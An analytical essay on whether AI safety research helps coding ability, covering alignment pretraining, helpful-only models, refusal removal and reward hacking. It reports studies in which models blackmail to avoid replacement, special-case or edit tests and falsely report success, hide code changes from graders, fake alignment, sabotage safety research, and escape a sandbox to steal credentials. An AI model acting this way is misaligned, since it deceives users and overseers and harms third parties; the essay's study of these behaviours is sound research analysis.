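Newer studies have better designs, but they mostly measure how models behave. For *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They trained the baseline on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of ordinary text, and another model on the same kind of text plus about 1% synthetic documents in which AI systems face high-stakes choices and behave well. In test scenarios with one good and one bad option, the baseline picked the bad option 45% of the time and the other model 9%.

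All the models then received identical post-training, and the researchers tested them on seven ability benchmarks. The baseline averaged 49%, and the model trained on the extra documents throughout pretraining averaged 45%. Two models trained on them only near the end of pretraining averaged 47%. The order of the scores varied by test. In school mathematics, the baseline scored 35%, the model with documents throughout 30%, and the two late versions 37% and 36%.

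None of the seven benchmarks tests coding. One tests instruction-following, and every model scored 61% or 62% on it, which doesn't support the idea that better conduct makes a model better at following instructions. The fall in the average is also hard to interpret. Each model took about 20,000 hours of computing on high-end chips, so Tice and colleagues trained each one only once, and a difference of 2 to 4 points may be partly chance.

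In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents discussing a Model Spec, a developer's description of how its model should behave. They then fine-tuned the models on conversations that followed the spec. Their test put a model in charge of a company's email and let it discover that it might be replaced, with a chance to do something harmful to prevent this. Together, the two steps cut the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in one 32-billion-parameter model and from 54% to 7% in another. Fine-tuning on conversations with written-out reasoning, but without the documents, left the rates at 48% and 14%. These rates are averages over four training runs. Repeated runs like these would be useful evidence about coding, but the researchers' post gives no coding score.

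Kutasov and colleagues worked on Claude itself, mostly Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Training on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting temptations much like those in the test reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the assistant explaining its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. The most efficient method used conversations quite different from the test, in which Claude advised users who faced ethical dilemmas of their own. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of examples modelled on the test. Separately, training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

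They also checked whether the improvement would survive reinforcement learning. They prepared four versions of a small Claude model, one without the constitution documents and three with them, and gave all four the same further RL. The versions with the documents kept behaving better than the one without. This is close to a comparison of coding ability with and without safety methods, but the RL tasks were about avoiding harm, not programming, and the post includes no coding scores. Putting the same four versions through coding RL and then a coding benchmark would have given much better evidence of how safety research affects coding.

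Anthropic has applied these techniques to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. That release also brought a jump on Epoch's general index, but this doesn't show that the techniques caused the jump, because a new model differs from the last one in many ways. Kutasov and colleagues mention that companies had been rapidly expanding their RL environments for other abilities.

Training a model for a task can also change its conduct. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) started with Qwen and Llama models of 3 billion to 32 billion parameters that already refused harmful requests. They used reinforcement learning to train the models to answer questions with a search tool, rewarding correct answers. Under normal conditions, the models still refused about as often as before. But when a simple trick made them search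 before they could refuse, the safety of their search queries fell by up to 69.6% relative to the original models. Accuracy on ordinary questions rose over the same training steps.

This matters for the design of the test, because safety training may partly wear off when heavy task training follows it. A null result on coding could then mean that little of the safety training was left by the time of the test. This loss is hard to reconcile with the persistence that Kutasov and colleagues found, but a difference in rewards may explain it. Their RL rewarded harmless behaviour, while the RL here rewarded only correct answers, as coding RL usually does.

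Yang and colleagues also tried a remedy, which subtracted reward during reinforcement learning whenever the model's internal state moved in a direction they had linked to harmful searches. It restored safety to its original level within 200 training steps, used only 0.3% more computing power, and neither helped nor hurt accuracy. Of all these experiments, this one comes closest to the right structure because it adds a safety method to task training, keeps compute nearly equal, and measures success at the task. However, the task was answering questions, not writing software.

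### Helpful-only models and other ways to remove refusals

Anthropic often makes a helpful-only version of a new model, trained to follow requests without the usual refusals. Its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models, describe tests on these versions. For example, the 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes using them as part of the testing for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. The purpose is to measure abilities that refusals would otherwise hide.

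Comparing a helpful-only model with the released one gives a partial ablation of safety training. On dangerous tasks, a gap between their scores mostly measures refusals. Comparing them on everyday programming would be more useful, since a model seldom has any reason to refuse it, but Anthropic advertises coding scores for the released model, normally without a helpful-only score beside them. If both scores were available and turned out equal, we would learn that refusal training doesn't harm ordinary coding, but much less about whether safety research helps it.

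A helpful-only model still contains a lot of safety work. In their 2022 experiments, Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers who rated responses for helpfulness to choose the more "helpful and honest" one. A model trained only on those ratings therefore skipped the training against harm but was still trained in honesty. It also went through preference training, which began as a safety technique. A modern helpful-only Claude could likewise retain the effects of constitution documents, character training or better graders, depending on when Anthropic splits it off. If the split comes from an earlier checkpoint, the helpful-only and standard versions will also have had different amounts of training.

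Bai and colleagues compared helpful-only models with models trained to be both helpful and harmless. The helpful-only models were far easier to prompt into giving harmful answers. The two goals also conflicted, since a preference model trained on only one kind of rating did worse than chance on the other. This conflict was weaker in larger models. When the researchers gave the harmlessness ratings ten times as much weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion. Their Python experiment did not separate the two kinds of training, so it can't show which of them produced the gain.

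Outside Anthropic, people remove refusals from open models by editing the models' internal numbers or by training them further. David and Gervais compared four such models with the originals, giving each model five attempts at each of 30 security tasks. The models worked as agents in a closed test environment, where they had to find planted weaknesses, show that they were real, check repairs and write reports.

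Removing the restrictions from Google's Gemma 4 appeared to help a great deal. The unrestricted 31-billion-parameter version succeeded in 14.0% of attempts (21 successes), compared with 0.7% (1 success) for the original. The unrestricted 26-billion-parameter version succeeded in 10.7% of attempts, compared with 0.0% for the original. Qwen2.5-Coder did worse with fewer restrictions, succeeding in 2.0% of attempts, compared with 5.3% for the original. The modified Llama model could barely use the tools.

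The 31-billion-parameter Gemma models never refused in any recorded attempt, so visible refusals can't explain the gap. Gaps also appeared on ordinary coding tasks, which David and Gervais had included as a control. Whoever removed the restrictions may have changed other things about the model, and the versions may also differ in how they were compressed to run on smaller machines. The Gemma result therefore doesn't prove that safety training cripples security work. The harness also affected results. In early trials with a strict tool format, several of the original models failed mainly because they got the format wrong, so the researchers switched to a harness that repaired common mistakes.

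The study is good evidence that removing refusals from a finished model is a poor substitute for training one without them. A proper test would take a checkpoint from before the refusal training and train it both with and without refusals, which requires access to that checkpoint.

### Signs that a test has misled

Tests on small models can be misleading about whether safety methods help or hurt performance. In the 2022 Python experiment, the smallest models showed a tax, while the largest showed a bonus. Bai and colleagues warn that studying alignment only in small models could lead to wrong conclusions. They add that their human feedback came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so it may have suited models of that size better. The losses in *Alignment Pretraining* come from models about half the size of the smallest that showed a bonus in 2022, which is another reason not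 to apply those losses to Claude.

Unequal compute is harder to spot. OpenAI's fix for the alignment tax doubled reinforcement learning time, so the fixed model had the advantage of more compute. Even then, all of InstructGPT's training used less than 2% of the compute used to train GPT-3, and a fair comparison would include other ways OpenAI could have used the same amount.

In the Model Spec experiments, one of the two models needed about 60 times less fine-tuning data if it had first been trained on documents about the spec. But when Li and colleagues fine-tuned that model on enough conversations with written-out reasoning, it did about as well without the documents. A comparison using only one small amount of fine-tuning data would have exaggerated the method's value. Claims about coding also need comparisons with more training, because a safety method might only help a model sooner reach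 a level it would have reached anyway with more coding RL.

It also helps to compare a method with the simplest alternative. A coding gain from resource-intensive preference training is less impressive if a short prompt produces a larger one. Formatting can also matter more than the method under study. On Lambada, a word-prediction test, Askell and colleagues found that formatting details changed the score much more than their alignment prompt did.

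Finally, most coding benchmarks don't measure honesty or judgement, which safety training aims to improve. For example, the prompt that beat preference training on HumanEval introduced the assistant as honest, then had it present each answer with the words "I've tested this function myself so I know that it's correct." The model hadn't tested anything, but its score still went up because the grader only ran the code.

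Tests of agents have the same limitation. If two agents fail a task and only one admits it, an automatic grader gives both zero, though a programmer would much rather work with the honest one. An agent that stops to ask about an ambiguous request may also get zero, because no one is there to answer, while an agent that guesses will sometimes be right.

A better test would include some deliberately ambiguous tasks and a simulated user who can answer questions. It would compare each agent's final report with what the code does, and measure how long a human reviewer needs to make the work usable. None of the experiments described here did this for coding, so even the favourable results from 2022 cover only a narrow part of what a programmer would call coding strength.

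## Work against cheating on coding tasks

Safety research is hardest to separate from coding training in the case of reward hacking, because fixing it corrects both a safety problem and a product fault. A coding agent that fakes a passing test has misled its user and delivered code that doesn't work.

### How a model learns to special-case tests

In reinforcement learning on a coding task, the grader usually gives an attempt a reward of 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. It doesn't check how the attempt passed.

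According to Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, typically tried several general solutions first and turned to shortcuts only after repeated failures, for example when two tests contradicted each other. It then either edited the test or added code that recognised a particular test and returned the expected value (special-casing). Such an attempt earns the same reward as an honest solution, so the model becomes a little more likely to do it again.

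In one of Anthropic's tests, a user asked for a function that computes integrals, but one of the four test cases had a wrong expected answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a correct function, couldn't work out why that case failed, and eventually added lines that returned the expected number for all four cases. It reported success and described the special cases as a way to "ensure exact matching".

Some cheats produce good code. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes models that look up the published fix for a bug instead of working it out. For example, a model asked to repair the testing tool pytest installed a newer release and read the answer in its source code. That would be sensible in many real jobs, but in training it teaches the model to find existing answers, which doesn't help with a new bug.

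### An example in which a fifth of the passes are cheats

Suppose a model makes 50 attempts at an easy task and 50 at a hard one. The numbers are invented.

| Task | Honest passes | Cheats that pass | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 38 | 0 | 12 |
| Hard | 2 | 10 | 38 |

The grader rewards 50 attempts, of which 10 are cheats. The developer sees a success rate of 50%, but the true rate is 40%.

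A common training method compares each attempt with the others at the same task. The advantage of an attempt is its reward minus the average reward for that task:

A = R − R̄

Training makes the steps in an attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage, A, is positive and less likely if it is negative, and a larger advantage produces a proportionally larger change. On the hard task, 12 of the 50 attempts pass, so the average reward is 0.24 and each pass has an advantage of 0.76. The advantages of the ten cheats add up to 7.6, and those of the two honest solutions add up to 1.52. Training on this task therefore pushes the model towards cheating five times as strongly as towards solving the problem.

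The easy task adds 38 × 0.24 = 9.12 of positive advantage for honest work. Over both tasks, cheating attempts make up 20% of the rewarded attempts but receive about 42% of the positive advantage (7.6 of 18.24). Their share is this large because they occur where honest success is rare, and the method gives the most weight to rare successes.

If a detector catches all ten cheats and sets their reward to zero, the average on the hard task falls to 0.04. Each honest solution then has an advantage of 0.96, and each cheat has −0.04, the same as any other failure. If the detector catches only eight, two cheats are still rewarded, as many as the honest solutions. If it catches all ten but also wrongly flags the two honest solutions, the model learns nothing from the hard task.

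### Better graders, detection and changed instructions

Developers can make cheating harder by repairing the environment. Xiaomi removed build logs, leftover patches and caches that could reveal a solution, deleted the later part of each project's change history, and cut off network access to published fixes. It then used a separate "hack agent" to look for remaining weaknesses. The agent found many that Xiaomi had not seen in training, and the company repeated the cleaning and searching until the agent could no longer cheat in any environment.

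Detection catches some of the cheating that these repairs don't prevent. Xiaomi's automated grader reads a group of attempts together and sets the reward to zero when it confirms that a solution came from a leaked answer. The share of confirmed cheats stayed below 2% throughout the final training run, though this excludes any that the grader missed.

A grader can also judge the quality of solutions that pass the tests. On some tasks, Xiaomi multiplies the test result by one score for the code and another for how the model worked. A passing solution with scores of 0.9 and 0.5 earns 0.45, while a failing one earns nothing regardless of its scores. On most other coding tasks, the grader ranks the passing attempts and shifts credit from the worse ones to the better ones.

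Xiaomi tested this ranking by training its smaller model on code with and without it. Without the ranking, the model's attempts quickly grew longer, more of them hit the length limit, and the pass rate became hard to improve. With it, the pass rate kept rising through step 52, where the comparison ended. This is some of the best public evidence that better grading produces a better coding model. But the grader both penalized cheating and rewarded tidy code, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from less cheating.

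Anthropic describes similar measures for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025. It improved the classifiers that search training transcripts for cheating, trained human reviewers to recognise it, and closed loopholes in its environments. It also changed the instructions in those environments to match what the grader rewarded.

Inoculation prompting means telling the model in its instructions that cheating is allowed. When a model is rewarded for taking a shortcut that its instructions forbid, training reinforces disobedience as well as the shortcut. Researchers hope that if the instructions permit the shortcut, the model won't learn to misbehave elsewhere, because taking it isn't disobedient.

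Inoculation prompting, unlike a repaired grader, leaves the rewards for cheating in place, so the model's coding practice is as corrupted as before. In the example above, each of the ten cheats would keep its advantage of 0.76. If work against cheating made Claude a better programmer, the repairs and the detectors are more likely causes than inoculation, even though inoculation is the method most clearly aimed at safety.

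### Anthropic's published rates

Anthropic published a systematic comparison in the system card for the Claude 4 models. The figures below include a correction from September 2025.

| Test | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating-prone problems, judged by a classifier | 44% | 4% | 9% |
| Cheating-prone problems, judged by hidden tests | 23% | 12% | 13% |
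| Impossible tasks, ordinary prompt | 78% | 51% | 51% |
| Impossible tasks, prompt against cheating | 80% | 7% | 19% |
| First training environment | 54% | 13% | 15% |
| Second training environment | 4% | 2% | 2% |

Anthropic summarises these results as an average reduction of 69% for Sonnet 4 and 67% for Opus 4. The corrected rates average 47% for Sonnet 3.7 and 18% for Opus 4, a drop of about 61%. The 67% figure may therefore predate the correction.

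The choice of problems also favours the newer models. Anthropic hand-picked the cheating-prone problems from those on which Sonnet 3.7 had already shown some tendency to cheat, and almost any other model would look better on such a list. Hidden tests, which run the finished code on cases the model never saw, come closest to measuring whether the code works. On those tests, the rate fell by only about half.

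The impossible tasks cannot be passed honestly because a test has a bug or a component is missing. The Claude 4 models still cheated on them about half the time by default, but they responded well to a prompt asking for a general solution and an honest report of any problem. With that prompt, Opus 4 told the user that the fourth integral test was wrong, while Sonnet 3.7 still wrote a special case to pass it. This difference may matter more to a programmer than the average cheating rate, because a one-paragraph instruction now worked.

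Progress against cheating on impossible tasks was uneven in 2026. The rates for Claude Mythos Preview come from *Reward Hacking*, an outside summary of the model's system card, and the rates for the two Opus models come from the technology site All Things How.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt against cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20% |
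| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45% | 12.5% |

Every rate here is a multiple of 2.5%, so the test may have had as few as 40 attempts. With 40 attempts, the standard error on a rate of 45% would be about 8 points, so Mythos Preview's lead under the ordinary prompt could be chance. Anthropic may also have changed the tasks since 2025, so comparing these rates with Claude 4's is risky.

Claude's coding improved a great deal between Opus 4 and Opus 4.7, while the default rate of cheating on impossible tasks stayed close to half. A fall in this tendency is therefore unlikely to have driven most of the improvement. Cheating during training might have fallen much further, though, because developers can remove impossible tasks and broken tests from their environments.

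Cheating had not disappeared from training by late 2026. Anthropic (2026) reports on its Transparency Hub that Claude hid code changes from the automated grader to pass some training exercises. Anthropic then gave models records of such sessions and asked them to summarize the work. The request did not mention the hidden changes, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 disclosed them 96.2% of the time. This disclosure is useful to users, but the test measures honesty after cheating, so a model could score higher without cheating less.

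### The study of emergent misalignment

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They wanted to know whether a model that learns to cheat on coding tasks also behaves worse elsewhere. Researchers call this spread from one narrow habit to general misconduct emergent misalignment.

*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes how Anthropic researchers taught a pretrained model about several ways to cheat, through either synthetic documents or hints in the prompt. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on real Anthropic coding environments that were vulnerable to those cheats. Finally, they ran six tests for misconduct unrelated to the training tasks.

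After the model learned to cheat, it also sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to be aligned. Either preventing the cheating or making the safety training more varied stopped this. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that the most reliable remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated but did not become more broadly misaligned.

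All six tests measured the model's conduct, not whether it had become a better or worse programmer. The training rewards can't measure that either, because a model that cheats on nearly every task gets excellent scores whatever its skill.

Outside attempts to repeat the study have had mixed results. Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, trained open models of 7 billion to 120 billion parameters on programming-contest problems with three built-in loopholes. Most learned to cheat, but how much they misbehaved in other ways varied from test to test. One 7-billion-parameter model framed a colleague in 65% of trials in a fictional office, but gave misaligned answers to general questions only 2.5% to 5.5% of the time. When the team repeated the training with the same recipe, the framing rate was 39%. They also tried permissive instructions on that model, and misconduct on two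 of the tests was highest with those instructions, the opposite of Anthropic's result.

Jose and Stastny had more success with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 103 coding problems whose tests they had deliberately made wrong. Across five runs, the models that learned to cheat had misalignment scores of 0.25 to 0.36. Adding the line "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case" brought the scores down to about the level of models that had never learned to cheat. Closing the loopholes also worked. Training models beforehand on 56,000 synthetic documents with the same message didn't help, and those that learned to cheat scored even worse, at 0.37 to 0.55. These models had said they approved of reward hacking, so a developer who only questioned them would have thought the documents had worked.

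*Countdown-Code* (2026) tested whether the permission also makes a model cheat after training. Two Qwen models of 7 and 8 billion parameters cheated on arithmetic puzzles almost every time when a line in the prompt encouraged it, and almost never once the researchers removed the line. Golechha and colleagues' models cheated without such encouragement, so how much the line matters may depend on the task.

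In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model of Opus size on 80 of Anthropic's environments that they knew were open to cheating. They consider this a plausible stand-in for a training run without the company's work against cheating. In simulated security tests, the model broke out of its closed environment, stole credentials and attacked other companies' systems to get at an answer key. Before this training, the model never made unauthorised attacks.

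A customer could hardly trust such an agent with a real codebase, so advocates of safety research have a serious argument. Reliability is part of coding strength, and Claude might have been unsafe to sell as an agent if nobody had dealt with the cheating. But the comparison overstates the contribution of alignment research, because a commercial developer without an alignment team would presumably have repaired some of those 80 environments too. Qi and colleagues' summary also gives no ordinary coding score for the model, so readers can't tell whether the cheating reduced the model's skill.

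### Safety training and the design of environments

Safety training could also reduce cheating indirectly. In standard reinforcement learning, a model learns only from its own attempts. If earlier training has made cheating very unlikely, the grader will rarely have a chance to reward it.

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, found evidence of this, though not in coding. They trained 11 chat models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters to please simulated users. Half the users in each environment had short-sighted preferences, such as wanting to hear that it was fine to start smoking. Harmful advice could therefore earn a high reward, but so could safe answers.

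In an environment where the model acted as a therapist, larger models behaved harmfully less often. The rank correlation between size and harmful behaviour was −0.84, on a scale from −1 to 1. Two 7-billion-parameter models without chat and safety training did about as badly as the smallest chat models, which suggests that training, rather than size, protected the larger models.

The pattern reversed in two other environments, where larger models behaved worse when giving general advice (a correlation of 0.81) and answering political questions (0.72). To find the cause, Eshuijs and colleagues changed the advice environment step by step to resemble the therapy one. Giving the model the role of a therapist was enough to break the link between size and harm. To come close to the protective effect of size seen in the therapy environment, they also had to remove clues in the users' writing style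 that revealed who wanted flattery. Larger models were better both at responding to an explicit reason for caution and at exploiting a subtle hint about what would score well.

Coding environments contain both kinds of signal. An instruction to write a general solution is an explicit reason for caution, and a visible test file is a strong hint about the grader. If the finding carries over, the same safety training could suppress special-casing in one coding environment and do little in another. Giving safety training a fixed share of the credit for Claude's coding would then make no sense, because its effect would depend on environments that other staff may have built. But the finding may well not carry over, because special-casing a broken test may not look harmful to a model, whereas recommending cigarettes to someone seeking flattery is plainly harmful.

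### Useful code and benchmark scores

Less cheating can lower an agent's score. In the invented example, the measured success rate would fall from 50% to 40% once the grader started catching cheats. Users would lose nothing, since the model would produce as many working solutions as before. They would be better off if the model honestly reported failure on the ten tasks where it used to cheat.

Likewise, on any benchmark with faulty tests, a model fails the task if it points out the fault and passes if it special-cases the test. Anthropic seems to have had this kind of trade-off in mind in early 2025, when it promised further work on special-casing "while maintaining the model's strong performance on programming tasks."

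Some cheating comes from memorized fixes, which better instructions can't prevent. The security company Endor Labs ran Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code on 200 tasks and confirmed cheating on 38, the most it had recorded since tightening its prompts. In nearly all of these cases, the model reproduced a fix from its training data. A score on public software problems may therefore overstate the ability of a model trained on more data, and it is weaker evidence of skill with unfamiliar code than it seems.

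Over a longer training run, honest grading may both raise the score and help the user, as it did for Xiaomi. When Xiaomi's auditors read the code as a project's maintainers would, they found that models trained without the quality grader increasingly hid errors, loosened checks and added speculative code to try to pass. Models trained with the grader wrote smaller patches that were easier to maintain. Customers who had to work with the code would notice this difference, though a test suite would miss most of it.

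### Who deserves the credit

Advocates of safety research say that alignment researchers found and fixed a fault that made coding agents unreliable. The best evidence is Anthropic's account of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. User testing had missed the special-casing because it was rare in normal use and mostly appeared after several failed attempts. Automated classifiers found it in training transcripts "as part of our broader safety monitoring framework", and Anthropic made partial fixes before launch.

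Anthropic's alignment researchers had also been studying cheating before Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released. In 2024, the company's Alignment Science team published a paper on how models that learn to game their tasks may progress to worse behaviour. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, a later paper by Hu, Wright and colleagues on the same team, showed that training a model on documents about Claude's tendency to cheat could make it cheat more or less. This work doesn't prove that the team repaired Claude's coding environments, and Anthropic doesn't name the people or teams behind the fixes in Claude 4.

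Customer complaints could explain the effort that went into reducing cheating in Claude 4, but not the original discovery, which came before Claude 3.7 Sonnet launched. Sceptics say that customers complained and any developer would have fixed the problem. The dates fit fairly well, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet launched with only partial fixes and customers used it for three months before Claude 4 brought the large reductions. People who ran Claude Code on long jobs were the most likely to encounter the cheating, and they were also the customers Anthropic most wanted to keep.

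Xiaomi's work supports the sceptics on one point. A commercial rival did build elaborate defences against cheating, and it had an obvious reason to, since cheating spoils expensive training. But Xiaomi published in October 2026, long after Anthropic and others had described the problem and several remedies, so its work can't show how quickly a developer would have built such defences without that earlier research. Xiaomi also calls some of its training examples "alignment data", which again raises the question of what counts as safety research.

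Anthropic writes that reward hacking was particularly pronounced in Sonnet 3.7 compared with the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so part of the later improvement undid damage from Anthropic's own reinforcement learning. Undoing that damage improved Claude, but it contributed to Claude's lead over its rivals only if they had the same fault and took longer to fix it.

Internal records could settle much of this. Dated logs would show whether classifiers or customers flagged the cheating first, and whether complaints changed the priority of the work. The change history of the environments and graders would show who repaired them, which team they were on and whether they used methods from published alignment research. To measure how the repairs affected coding ability, Anthropic would need two training runs on the same tasks, one with the old graders and one with the new, both scored on hidden tests.

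Rivals' records matter just as much, especially the dates when each company first noticed special-casing and when its rate on a common test fell below some fixed level. Cheating rates for today's models can't replace these dates, because two companies may have reached the same rate a year apart. A good comparison would be a company with strong coding models and no alignment team, which rules out OpenAI because it publishes its own alignment work on models that pursue whatever their grader rewards. If the comparison company fixed the problem as fast as Anthropic without borrowing Anthropic's methods, safety research would deserve little credit for the fix, even if safety researchers at Anthropic did all the work.

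## Pretraining, reinforcement learning and coding data

In December 2026, Anthropic published figures that let outsiders do a small part of this separation. They include data on three Claude models that did equally well in pretraining but ended up with quite different abilities. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was responding to an OpenAI proposal that AI companies agree on limits based on pretraining loss, not trying to explain why Claude is good at programming.

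### Three Claude models with the same pretraining loss

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives the pretraining loss of Claude models going back to Claude 1. To calculate it, a developer runs a model on text it has never seen and records the probability p that the model gave to each actual next token. The loss is the average of −ln p. If a model gave two tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, its loss on them would be (0.69 + 0.22) / 2 ≈ 0.46.

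For ability after all training, Kaplan used AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind Epoch's index. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark depends only on the model's ability C, the benchmark's difficulty D, and a slope α, which controls how quickly scores rise with ability:

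score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the known scores, 1,324 in this paper. This puts two models on one scale even if they have no benchmarks in common.

On the paper's original scale, ability rose from 1.81 for the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 2.22 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That would raise the score on a hypothetical benchmark with D = 2 and α = 4 from 32% to 71%. Both models would score above 99% on a much easier benchmark with D = 0.5. Ho and colleagues also fitted a formula linking ability to METR's task lengths, and under it the same rise corresponds to software tasks about 4.5 times as long.

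*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, gives the values from Kaplan's charts. The second model here is the October 2024 upgrade of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which many people call Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet (October 2024) | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 0.279 | 140.5 |

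The loss stayed the same while the score on Epoch's index rose by about 10 points. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, so 10 points is roughly nine months of progress at the frontier.

Anthropic's version of the index includes internal benchmarks, according to the reference page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, and outsiders can't check those. But the three models' scores rose by about as much on Epoch's own index, so the internal benchmarks can't explain the rise. The models also improved at programming, with Anthropic's published scores on SWE-bench Verified going from 33.4% to 49.0% to 62.3%.

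### A ceiling for alignment training

If pretraining contributed almost nothing to the rise, most of the 10 points must have come from post-training. They didn't necessarily come from coding RL, because post-training also includes alignment training. Kaplan says the RL stage teaches models to write code and solve science problems, and also to be "helpful, honest, and harmless", which makes the two contributions hard to separate.

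Alignment training therefore contributed at most the 10 points, and possibly none of them. It could even have lowered the score by a few points, which better coding RL then made up for.

The ceiling assumes that the rest of post-training didn't lower the score overall. If some other change, such as making the model cheaper to run, lowered the score by 2 points, alignment training and RL would together have added 12, and alignment training alone could have added more than 10. The ceiling is therefore not a strict mathematical bound, though this seems unlikely to matter much.

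A bigger limitation is that the ceiling covers only changes between versions. The first Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already been through Anthropic's alignment training, so any effect of that training on its ability is included in the 130 points it started with. The comparison puts an upper limit on how much new or better alignment training added between June 2024 and February 2025, but it doesn't show how Claude would perform without any alignment training.

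Still, the timing gives some reason to think that alignment training contributed much less than 10 points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone accounts for 7.6 of them, and Anthropic found that it cheated on tests far more than its predecessor. Work against reward hacking can hardly have caused the largest gain if reward hacking got worse at the same time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could also reason at length before answering, which gives a model more computation per question. Other alignment work, such as character training, might have helped, but nobody has published a reason to think it helped that much.

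The equal losses also need some care, because pretraining can improve without lowering the loss. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's view that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper one. Kaplan also lists ways a company could make its loss look worse without weakening the finished model. It could change how the learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) shrinks at the end of pretraining, train on additional objectives, or leave the test text in a format the model isn't used to. He raises these as ways to get around a limit, and nothing suggests that Anthropic did any of them to the three Sonnets. Because the loss is an average over all tokens, it can also hide an improvement on the few that matter most for solving a problem.

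According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), each company measures loss on its own code. If so, the three Sonnets were equally good at predicting Anthropic's code after pretraining, which makes it less likely that more or better code in pretraining caused the gain.

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, would probably object to crediting the whole gain to later training. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most other methods in AI only harness the intelligence that comes from learning to predict text. On this view, RL produced a 10-point gain in the Sonnets by harnessing what they had learned in pretraining, and the same RL would have produced less in a weaker pretrained model. Because the two interact in this way, their shares of credit depend on the method used to divide it. This doesn't affect the ceiling, which concerns only what changed between the three models.

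### GPT-4o and o1

OpenAI had published its own losses two weeks earlier, and Kaplan scored the finished models on AECI.

| Model | Pretraining loss (OpenAI's measure) | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had clearly better pretraining than GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher. The reasoning model o1 scored 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o with practically the same loss. So at OpenAI, in this period, a new kind of post-training raised the score more than a large improvement in pretraining did.

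*RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, says that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) similarly interprets OpenAI's figures to mean that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models.

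Anthropic's 0.279 and OpenAI's 0.904 aren't comparable because the two companies used different text and units. Only the shapes of the curves can be compared. The index has a smaller problem, since Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public ones. This affects the ranking of Claude against GPT, but not the gap between GPT-4o and o1. Mowshowitz also worries that OpenAI's test set is small and that the company changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The tokenization change doesn't obviously affect a comparison that starts with GPT-4o.

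OpenAI's 15.5-point gain weakens the case that Claude's 10-point gain needs a special explanation. OpenAI started from the same position and gained more without Claude's constitution or character training, so methods unique to Anthropic can't be necessary for a gain of this size. But OpenAI does alignment training too, and o1 went through it. The difference between GPT-4o and o1 is therefore another upper limit on the effect of RL, not a measurement of RL without alignment training. It also doesn't prove that the two companies' gains had the same cause.

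The scale of RL does not easily explain Claude's lead in programming, because OpenAI scaled up RL first. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's faster progress since late 2025 may just be the same speed-up from RL that OpenAI had a year earlier. If heavy RL were enough to produce a lead in programming, OpenAI should have had that lead throughout 2025. Any RL explanation of Claude's lead must therefore also consider what Anthropic trained on, or how well it trained.

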